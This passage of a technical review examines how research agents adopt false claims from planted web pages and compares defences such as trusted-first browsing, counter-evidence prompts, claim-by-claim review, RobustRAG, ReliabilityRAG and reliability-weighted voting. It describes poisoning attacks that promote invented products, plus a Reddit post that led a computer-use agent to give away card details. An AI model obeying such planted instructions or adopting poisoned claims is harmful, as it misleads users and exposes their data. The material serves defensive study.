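*q*\* = (*L* − *F*) / ((1 − *t*) + (*L* − *F*)) = 0.40 / 1.38 ≈ 29%

With these numbers, visiting trusted sources first is better if the agent stops after one page in more than 29% of runs. This threshold depends heavily on *L*, the error rate when the false page comes last.

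| *L*, error rate when the false page comes last | Early stopping needed for trusted-first to win |
|---|---|
| 10% | Any |
| 20% | More than 9% |
| 30% | More than 17% |
| 50% | More than 29% |
| 70% | More than 38% |
| 90% | More than 45% |

Even if agents always believed a false page that came last, visiting trusted sources first would still be more robust as long as they stopped early in more than 48% of runs. If agents give extra weight to the first page, as anchoring predicts, *L* is smaller than *F* and visiting trusted sources first is more robust at any value of *q*.

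### Which numbers are realistic?

Real rates of early stopping fall both above and below 29%. In Xu and colleagues' software test, agents inspected only one program in 79 of 180 runs, or 44%. In the Synthetic Web, GPT-5 usually made at least five tool calls, so it probably stopped after one page much less often. Visiting trusted sources first should therefore help agents that stop early more than thorough ones.

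The value of *L* is harder to settle because the MisKnow-Agent experiments support two answers. If *F* and *L* are the adoption rates for false documents in the first search (40.5%) and after the last one (85.5%), the break-even point is about 31%. But rank within a result list made almost no difference to adoption, and if browsing order works the same way, visiting trusted sources first would be better at almost any rate of early stopping.

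If the agent keeps searching after it opens the untrusted pages, the small effect of rank is the better guide. If it opens them last and then writes its answer, the run is closer to the condition with late documents. A designer could reduce the risk in the second case by making the agent search again after it opens the untrusted pages.

The "reads everything" case may also be uncommon. Liu and colleagues found that agents typically opened only one to three pages per question. If a search returns three trusted pages, a trusted-first agent could stop reading before it reached the planted page. Trusted-first would then behave like trusted-only, apart from what the agent learned from the snippets.

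The agent could open the trusted page first, and the software could place that page's text last when the agent writes its answer. This might keep the advantages of both orders. If agents that kept reading after the trusted page then erred only 10% of the time, total errors would be 6% at *q* = 0.5 and 8.4% at *q* = 0.2. The change would help much only if late pages are influential because of their position in the text, rather than because no research follows them. No one appears to have tested it.

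The model also applies only to questions with a planted page at the top of the results. If that happens on one question in ten, and the two policies do equally well on the rest, the 29-point advantage at *q* = 0.5 shrinks to 2.9 points overall. The drawbacks of a trust list, however, apply to every question.

### When a trusted site carries an attacker's text

The assumption that only 2% of trusted pages are false is least plausible for sites that anyone can edit. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, the original study of the WARP attack, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds text to pages on such sites.

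Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as choosing antivirus software or cancelling a cable subscription, through three open-source research frameworks. User-written pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs the frameworks retrieved. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker can find a page to target by searching for the topic, without knowing what any user will ask.

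The researchers then added text to frequently retrieved pages as the frameworks received them, without changing the real web. The text promoted something invented, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. In one test, they added about 13 words to the snippet of a single page. In another, they did the same to the snippet of every retrieved page from one community, such as a subreddit (a discussion board within Reddit). In a third, they added about 130 words to the full text of three discussion threads.

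The table shows how many reports named the invented product. The first figure covers all runs, and the figure in brackets covers only runs that retrieved the altered text.

| Framework | One page (snippet) | Whole community (snippets) | Three threads (full text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 30.7% (50.6%) | 40.7% (61.0%) | 18.8% (52.5%) |
| STORM | 37.1% (48.6%) | 51.4% (56.9%) | 30.7% (40.6%) |
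| OmniThink | 21.7% (37.8%) | 20.0% (23.1%) | 18.3% (29.7%) |

The paper's abstract labels some of these results differently from the detailed results. It reports citation rates of 30% to 53% from poisoning an entire subreddit, with the added text making up 0.5% to 4% of the retrieved content. In the detailed results, both ranges come from the test with three threads, and 30% to 53% is the share of exposed runs that named the product. The 38% to 51% given earlier for a single page is also the share of exposed runs that named the product. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited that page.

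All three frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models might resist the attack better. The attack's success also depended on the topic. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of exposed runs for any framework, while an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100%. Outside the experiments, moderators of a subreddit about medical supplements recognised similar attacks on their own community after an early version of the paper became public, and they changed their rules.

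Zhang and colleagues did not test any trust-based order. Their results show that an attacker can place text on a well-known site, which undermines visiting trusted sources first only if the designer's list of trusted sources includes that site. A list based on popularity or links could easily include Reddit or Wikipedia, and the agent would then visit an altered page there earlier, while a list that excludes user-written sites would make it visit that page later.

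In the illustrative model, the damage from false trusted pages depends on how often the agent stops early. At *q* = 0.5, trusted-first keeps its advantage until 60% of trusted pages are false, but at *q* = 0.3, close to the break-even point, it loses that advantage at about 7%. A site's average accuracy can also be misleading, because an attacker chooses which page to alter. Even if 98% of a site's pages are accurate, the page an agent opens for a particular question may be the one the attacker edited.

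Moderation doesn't always catch false pages quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", in which one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history. The articles went undiscovered for more than a decade.

Links on trusted sites can also lead agents to malicious ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested an early version of Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer. They wrote a Reddit post that told agents to continue on another website, which asked for credit card details. The agent gave away private data in all ten trials that began with the post, but in none of the ten where it received the website's address directly.

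Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the trust that agents place in established platforms. But the post also contained an instruction to visit the site, so the trials changed more than the starting point. The attack used prompt injection on a 2025 system, and it provides little evidence about how current agents treat false claims. Still, it suggests that trusted-first browsing should score a linked page by its own site rather than by the site that linked to it.

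A single page can also mix trusted and untrusted text. *SPIDES* (2026), a security system for agents that operate a web browser, gives the example of a product page that contains both the shop's own text and customer reviews. If the agent trusts the whole page, a malicious review could trigger a purchase, but if it distrusts the whole page, the user has to approve every important action. Similarly, a search agent that scores trust by site would trust the reviews as much as the shop's own product details.

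### What a trust list costs

The simplest way to keep user-written pages out is to block their sites. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by removing all eight platforms from its results. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the framework didn't run extra searches to replace them. A model's rating of report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers say this rating may mostly reflect writing quality, so it could miss the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking also doesn't exclude editable sites that aren't on the list.

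Einarsson and colleagues measured a much larger loss of coverage with an extreme form of the trusted-only approach. Their service answered each of 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. The questions concerned Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks about joining the EU, but the articles dated from 2011 to 2013.

| Measure | Vetted articles | Open web |
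|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among answered questions | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answered questions | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The comparisons among answered questions are also rough, because the two methods answered different sets of questions. When the articles didn't cover a question, the model usually responded that they didn't instead of making up an answer. That may be better for a public service than a confident answer from a weak source, but the user still doesn't get the information.

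Open search also had drawbacks. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they checked. The live service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. This supports visiting trusted sources first over following search rank, since a fixed order could bring strong sources forward without discarding the rest. However, the study didn't include planted pages, so it can't show how well the vetted articles would protect against an attacker.

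A trust list can hide new evidence. Reviewers judged that the old, vetted articles did not answer 59% of the questions about current positions in the debate. Visiting trusted sources first keeps newer pages available, but an agent that stops after an old official page will not reach them. It may also miss the site of a small research group that has found an error in the accepted account, because that site may have no trust score.

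Official sources can also be wrong. If the regulator mistypes a date and the newspaper copies it, a trusted-first agent will read two pages that agree and have little reason to keep searching. Einarsson and colleagues mention New York City's official business chatbot, which told firms to break the law. A domain score would give such material the same authority as the city's correct pages.

Looking for trusted pages may also take extra searches. The regulator files the Tarnwick date under "energisation", so its register might not appear until the agent searches the regulator's site or tries another term. If the agent has a fixed number of searches, it will have fewer left for independent evidence.

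Someone also has to decide which sources go on the list. In the Icelandic test, the list came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from language models. The live service cited the project's site more than any other, and reviewers flagged 10% of those citations. The reviewers were students of European affairs and could see where each answer came from, so their own views could have influenced what they flagged.

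Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. They suggest that services could let users choose which sites to search, or show ratings from an independent organisation. Either option would make the choice of sources more visible. But a user who distrusts the mainstream media could then put conspiracy sites at the top of their list, and a trusted-first agent would visit those sites first.

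### Scoring pages or claims instead of sites

Several of these problems arise because one score covers a whole site. For example, Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers flagged pages from Vísir, an Icelandic news portal, eight times, but every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. Vísir keeps these pieces separate from its news. A policy that scored sections or individual pages could open the news reports first and the opinion pieces later.

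Scoring pages requires a reliable way to judge their content, however. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) reorders results by the estimated credibility of their content, and its accuracy depends heavily on the program that labels misinformation. The performance of seven labelling models on claims checked by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, changed substantially with the score below which a claim counted as misinformation. A page scorer must also read each page before the agent does, which takes extra computation, and a well-written planted page could fool it too.

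*MIRAGE* (2026) ranks claims by how many independent sources support them as well as by site trust. The number of supporters, *n*, adds log(1 + *n*) to a claim's score, and the site's trust value, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, adds half its value. Search rank only breaks ties. A claim therefore gains 0.69 from its first supporter, but at most 0.35 from appearing on a more trusted site.

This stops a high site score from overruling several independent sources, but it also lets an attacker override a trusted source with planted pages. Suppose the regulator's register, with a trust value of 0.90, is the only page that supports 2019. If we ignore rank, 2019 scores 0.69 + 0.45 = 1.14. One planted page supporting 2016, with a trust value of 0.20, gives that year a score of 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.79, so 2019 wins. If the system mistakes two such pages for independent sources, 2016 scores 1.10 + 0.10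 = 1.20 and wins.

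## Which other reading and checking rules help?

Trusted-first and the other ordering policies determine which page an agent opens first, so they can't help an agent that reads both the regulator's register and the planted page and then answers 2016. Other remedies specify what the agent should look for, check its claims against further evidence, or change how it combines pages. Some helped every model they were tested on, but others made at least one model less accurate.

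### Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence

In their test of users' wrong guesses, Xiao and Yu tried two additions to the agent's standing instructions, each one sentence long. One was to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The documents and the limit of eight tool calls stayed the same.

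The table shows how each instruction changed the results when the user suggested a wrong name. All figures are in percentage points, and "opened" means the share of runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Seek opposing evidence: opened | Read both sides: accuracy | Read both sides: opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
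| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Luna and Sol had failed mainly because their queries repeated the user's suggestion and rarely returned counter-evidence. When told to search for opposing evidence, Sol recovered almost all of its lost accuracy, but Luna stayed 13.5 points below its accuracy when the user made no suggestion.

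Reading both sides helped these two models only about half as much, probably because the rule covers only the candidates an agent has already seen. If every search returns pages about the user's candidate, the agent can follow the rule and still read only one side.

GLM-5 usually opened counter-evidence without being told to, so its problem was how it used what it read. Telling it to seek opposing evidence raised its accuracy by 30.1 points but barely changed what it opened. That gain is larger than the accuracy it lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, so the instruction must also have fixed other errors. It may have made GLM-5 more likely to name someone, since the model declined to name anyone in about a fifth of runs even when the user made no suggestion.

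These results support finding the failing step before choosing a remedy. For example, forcing GLM-5 to open more documents would have been pointless. But the diagnosis doesn't reliably predict whether a remedy will work, so designers also have to test the remedy on the model that will use it. MiniMax had much the same problem as GLM-5, yet the same instruction made it less accurate, even though it opened more counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next often left counter-evidence in its search results unopened. The rule about reading both sides should fix that, but it hardly helped.

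Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. They also didn't try either instruction in their experiment on result order, where three tool calls would leave little room for another search.

Rules that force more reading have better evidence as a remedy for early stopping. In SafeSearch, for example, requiring searches halved GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe answers. But such rules add searches to every question, including those with no planted page. More reading can also backfire. In *EcoGEO*, larger budgets led the agent to more pages by the same attacker.

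### Checking that the evidence fits the question

In *Lazy Grounding*, the planted pages contained true facts about a slightly different question. Such a page could pass a trust list or a fact-checker, so the agent has to notice the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues told the agent to keep the original question and its conditions fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On the question about Mercedes Sosa's albums, the agent would have to write that the count of two albums is for 2001 to 2009, which should reveal that 2000 is missing.

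They tested this instruction with GPT-5 mini on 100 questions from the xbench benchmark, with three runs per question.

| Measure | Original prompt | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the planted answer | 20.7% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy with planted pages | 52.0% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy without planted pages | 64.0% | 64.3% |

The check reduced adoption of the planted answer by 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.0, and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary searches. But accuracy with planted pages rose by only 1.7 points, so most of the runs that avoided the planted answer must have ended in another wrong answer or no answer. The check therefore does more to hinder an attacker trying to place a specific answer than to help a user get the right one.

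Filtering out pages laid out as questions and answers wouldn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Tongyi DeepResearch adopted the planted answer 23% of the time when the page stated it in an answer field and 19% of the time when the page stated it in ordinary prose.

### Checking claims before and after writing

Zhu and colleagues tested one defence during the research and another on the finished report. The first is a prompt, added to the user's question, that instructs the agent to treat everything it retrieves as unverified. The agent should rely on an important claim only if a primary source or several independent, reliable sources support it, and should qualify or omit claims that lack this support. The prompt also warns against counting sources that seem to repeat the same unsupported claim.

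The second defence gives the finished report to another agent that runs on the same model and can search:

1. The reviewing agent picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion.
2. It searches for evidence on each one.
3. It keeps a claim that the evidence supports and corrects one that the evidence contradicts.
4. If the evidence does neither, it qualifies or removes the claim.

The tests used DeerFlow with three models and false papers from prestigious-sounding institutions. The ranges below cover all three models, and the last column shows the model that did worst without a defence.

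| Defence | Adoption across three models | Adoption with Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76% | 76% |
| Prompt during research | 37–57% | 57% |
| Review of the finished report | 20–58% | 58% |
| Both | 15–62% | 62% |

Every defence helped every model, but even in the best result, 15% of reports still contained the false conclusion. Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. For Intern-S1-Pro, using both worked slightly worse than using either alone, although a difference of four or five points between sets of 100 reports could easily be chance.

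The reviewing agent searches the same collection as the first agent, including the planted documents. It could look up the invented setting in Gaussian 23, find the planted paper again and mark the claim as supported. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explains the result for Intern-S1-Pro. A stricter reviewer could ignore any source the report already cites, but an attacker who planted several pages might still fool it.

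The review requires at least one extra search and one judgement for every important claim. Its effect on true claims is unknown because the experiment measured only whether agents adopted the false conclusion. Under either rule, an agent could leave a true finding out of the report because it has only one source.

A review of the finished report might help most against false documents that arrive after the last search, because it adds research when the agent would otherwise do no more. Zhu and colleagues tested their defences only in the ordinary setting, so this is a guess.

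### Showing the model where its sources disagree

A reviewer can also tell the model about conflicts between documents and let it answer again, as in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026). The method breaks an answer into single claims, compares each claim with each document separately, and flags a claim if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, with ten web documents per question. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. A prompt that encouraged attention to the evidence, without any conflict report, raised Gemini's accuracy to 86.8%, so part of the gain came from more careful instructions.

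Most of the changed answers were improvements. Among the questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini had first answered 50 incorrectly and 171 correctly. Its second attempt corrected 74% of the wrong answers and made 2.9% of the correct ones wrong.

Liu and colleagues also asked a model to rate how trustworthy the documents were before it answered again. With this step, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03% to 85.19%. That is about one more correct answer out of roughly 800, far too small a gain to show that the ratings helped. The test included no planted pages, so it also can't show whether ratings would help against an attacker.

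One of the spoiled answers shows that a conflict report isn't enough, because it identifies where sources disagree but not which source is right. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After seeing the conflicts, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents supported that answer.

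Asking for balance has even less effect. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from conflicting documents and measured the share of the reports' claims that some documents supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51.3% with a plain prompt, 50.4% with advice to hedge and 50.2% with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. The measure may understate the benefit, since "one source gives 2019 and another gives 2016" can count as two one-sided claims even though the sentence reports the disagreement fairly.

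Checking each claim against each document is slow for long reports, because a report with 60 claims and 20 sources needs 1,200 comparisons. In the researchers' tests, which mostly involved single claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours to process 2,293 items.

### Answering from each page separately

Another group of methods stops a false page from influencing how the model reads the honest ones. The model reads each page or small group of pages separately and answers from it, and a program then combines the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version called RobustRAG.

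A simple vote illustrates the guarantee. Suppose a search returns ten pages and the attacker controls one. Of the other nine, six give the date as 2019, two mistakenly give 2018 and one gives no date. That puts 2019 four votes ahead. The attacker can add only one vote, so 2019 wins regardless of what the planted page contains or where it ranks. In general, an attacker with *k*′ pages can't change the result if the leading answer is ahead by more than *k*′ votes among the other pages.

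Free text makes voting harder, because "2019" and "it began supplying power in 2019" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards rare keywords and asks the model to answer from the rest, without showing it the pages.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. For 38% of the questions, its answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. The other answers had no such guarantee, but they weren't necessarily vulnerable. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

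The method needs a model call for every page or group. It also loses information, because the final answer comes from keywords alone. It could fail on a question like the one about the Norwick Trials, because the answer depends on four linked documents and no single page contains it.

### A method that also uses rank

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep the separate answers but use them only to decide which pages the model should read together at the end. Their basic method works as follows:

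1. The model answers the question from each page alone. The program drops any page that leads to "I don't know".
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The program looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another.
4. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages, comparing their best pages first.
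5. The model reads all the pages in the chosen set and writes the final answer.

Mathematicians call the set in step 3 a maximum independent set. Each page is a point, a line joins any two pages whose answers conflict, and the program looks for the largest group of points with no lines between them. For ten pages, the method requires ten separate answers and up to 45 comparisons. Finding the largest set takes milliseconds for up to 20 pages.

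Suppose an attacker's two planted pages rank first and fifth and give 2016, while the pages at ranks 2, 3 and 4 give 2019. The largest consistent set is {2, 3, 4}, so the planted pages are not in the model's input when the model writes the answer.

If the second model makes no mistakes, this works whenever the attacker controls fewer than half the pages. The honest pages agree with each other, so they form one consistent set. A planted page contradicts all of them, so any consistent set that includes a planted page contains only planted pages and is therefore smaller.

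Shen and colleagues also prove a result for a model that makes mistakes. Let *m* be the number of honest pages, *ε*₁ the chance of a false conflict between two honest pages, and *ε*₂ the chance of missing a conflict between an honest page and a planted one. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the pages, and the error rates must satisfy

*ε*₁ < *μ* / *m*

*ε*₂ < ((1 − *μ*) × *m* − 1) / ((1 + *δ*) × e × *m*)

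Here *μ* is a constant between 0 and ½, *δ* is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. Once there are enough pages, the chance that a planted page enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as more pages are added.

With eight honest pages, *μ* = 0.25 and a very small *δ*, these conditions require false conflicts to stay below about 3% and missed conflicts below about 23%. The limit on false conflicts falls as honest pages are added, to about 0.3% for 80. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues use has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure a slightly different task, but the figures suggest that the conditions may not hold in practice.

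The guarantee also assumes that honest pages agree. If the newspaper gives the date of the opening ceremony and the register gives the date of first supply, the program may treat the two dates as contradictory.

The experiments are a better guide to practical performance because the theorem gives no figure for ten pages. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, when an attacker controls one page in ten.

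| Method | No attack | Attacker at rank 1 | Attacker at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

These attacks used prompt injection, though Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims. ReliabilityRAG also lost less quality than RobustRAG on long answers. When there was no attack, GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored an average of 81.0 out of 100 with no defence, 80.1 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

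### What happens if the attacker ranks first?

ReliabilityRAG treats a high rank as a sign of reliability, but its guarantee assumes a limit on how many pages the attacker controls, not on where they rank. An attacker gains nothing by planting a page at the top as long as the error conditions hold and there are enough honest pages.

Rank matters when the largest consistent sets are tied, which can easily happen if only a few pages answer the question. In the Tarnwick results, the program would drop the newspaper because it covers the ceremony but not the first supply. If the program also dropped the travel guide, that would leave the planted page at rank 1, which gives 2016, and the register at rank 4, which gives 2019. Each forms a consistent set of one page, so the tie rule would select the planted page because it ranks higher. The model would then write its answer from that page alone,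 whereas an undefended agent would have seen both.

A designer could break ties with a trust list instead of search rank, or have the agent report the conflict. A trust list would favour the register here, but it has the same weaknesses as trusted-first browsing.

Rank plays a larger part in the version of ReliabilityRAG for long result lists. This version draws 20 small samples from 50 pages, answers from each sample and looks for the largest consistent group of answers. Each sample is two random draws, and each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the page above it. The top page therefore has about a 10% chance in each draw and appears in 3.8 of the 20 samples on average, compared with 0.8 if every page had an equal chance. Weighting by rank makes a false page at the top almost five times as influential, while a false page in last place almost never appears.

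The results match this pattern. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% without an attack, 72% with the attacker in last place and 54% with the attacker in first place. The 54% is still better than the undefended system's 41% with the attacker in the same position. Shen and colleagues also report that the method holds up fairly well when an attacker controls up to 40% of the pages, but those pages were at the bottom of the list. By the same arithmetic, the bottom 20 pages together have less than a 4% chance of being picked in each draw, so they matter less than the top page alone.

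The two teams disagree about whether rank deserves this trust. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues decline to treat rank as reliable because attackers can manipulate it. The attacks on user-written pages support Xiang and colleagues' view for topics where forums rank highly, since an attacker can edit a page that already ranks well.

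### Weighting sources by their record, or shuffling them

A vote can instead give more weight to sources with a better record. If there are two possible answers and the sources make mistakes independently, a source that is right with probability *p* usually gets a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the register is right 95% of the time and each of the attacker's sites is right 60% of the time. The register's weight is about 2.94 and each site's is about 0.41, so the register outvotes seven of the sites but loses to eight.

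*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) tests RA-RAG, a system that estimates these weights. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions as the number of hostile sources grows.

| Hostile sources | No defence | Equal votes | RobustRAG | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 40.8% | 68.6% | 53.1% | 71.5% |
| 5 | 28.7% | 55.4% | 35.5% | 67.0% |
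| 7 | 16.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% | 55.2% |

Weighting adds nothing when only one source is hostile, but it helps a lot when many are. With seven hostile sources, the undefended system did worse than the model without any documents (23.8%). RA-RAG came within a point of a version that used ideal weights, except with one hostile source, where it was 1.2 points behind, so errors in estimating reliability lowered its score only slightly in this test.

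Weighting sites by past accuracy works less well on the open web, because new sites have no record. An attacker could also build a good record by publishing accurate pages first. If each hostile site were right 90% of the time before the attack, its weight would be about 2.20, and two such sites would outvote the register.

Shuffling the results takes much less computation than any kind of vote, and it removes the advantage of first place without requiring a judgement about sources. If a program had randomly ordered the two conflicting results in Xiao and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol would have adopted the wrong name in about 45% of runs, compared with 68% when the wrong document came first. Shuffling would do little in MisKnow-Agent, where rank barely mattered. *Order-Oblivious Prompt Injection Attack to LLM Agents with Multi-source Data* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that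 works in any order, so shuffling doesn't stop it.

### Matching remedies to failures

These remedies address different failures, and no published experiment appears to have compared them on the same agent and the same planted pages. The results below come from different tasks, so they can't show which remedy is best overall.

| Failure | Remedy | Best result | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
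| Early stopping | Require a minimum number of searches | Unsafe answers fell from about 74% to 37% | More searching on every question | Extra searches can find more planted pages |
| One-sided reading | Search for evidence against the leading answer | GPT-5.6 Sol regained 40.0 of the 42.0 points it had lost | Tool calls that the agent could use elsewhere | MiniMax M2.5 lost another 10.5 points |
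| Faulty synthesis: evidence for a different question | State what each piece of evidence supports | Adoption fell from 20.7% to 14.3% | A longer prompt and more reasoning | Accuracy barely improved |
| Faulty synthesis: false claims in a report | Review the report claim by claim | Adoption fell from 60–76% to 20–58% | A search and a judgement for each important claim | The reviewer can find the planted pages again |
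| Forged trust: one impressive page | Answer from each page separately and keep the largest consistent set | Accuracy of 59.6% with the attacker ranked first, against 31.2% undefended | A model call for each page, plus comparisons | Ties go to the higher-ranked page |
| Forged trust: many agreeing pages | Weight votes by each source's record | Accuracy of 55.2% with seven hostile sources, against 31.2% with equal votes | A record for every source | New sites have no record, and attackers can build one |
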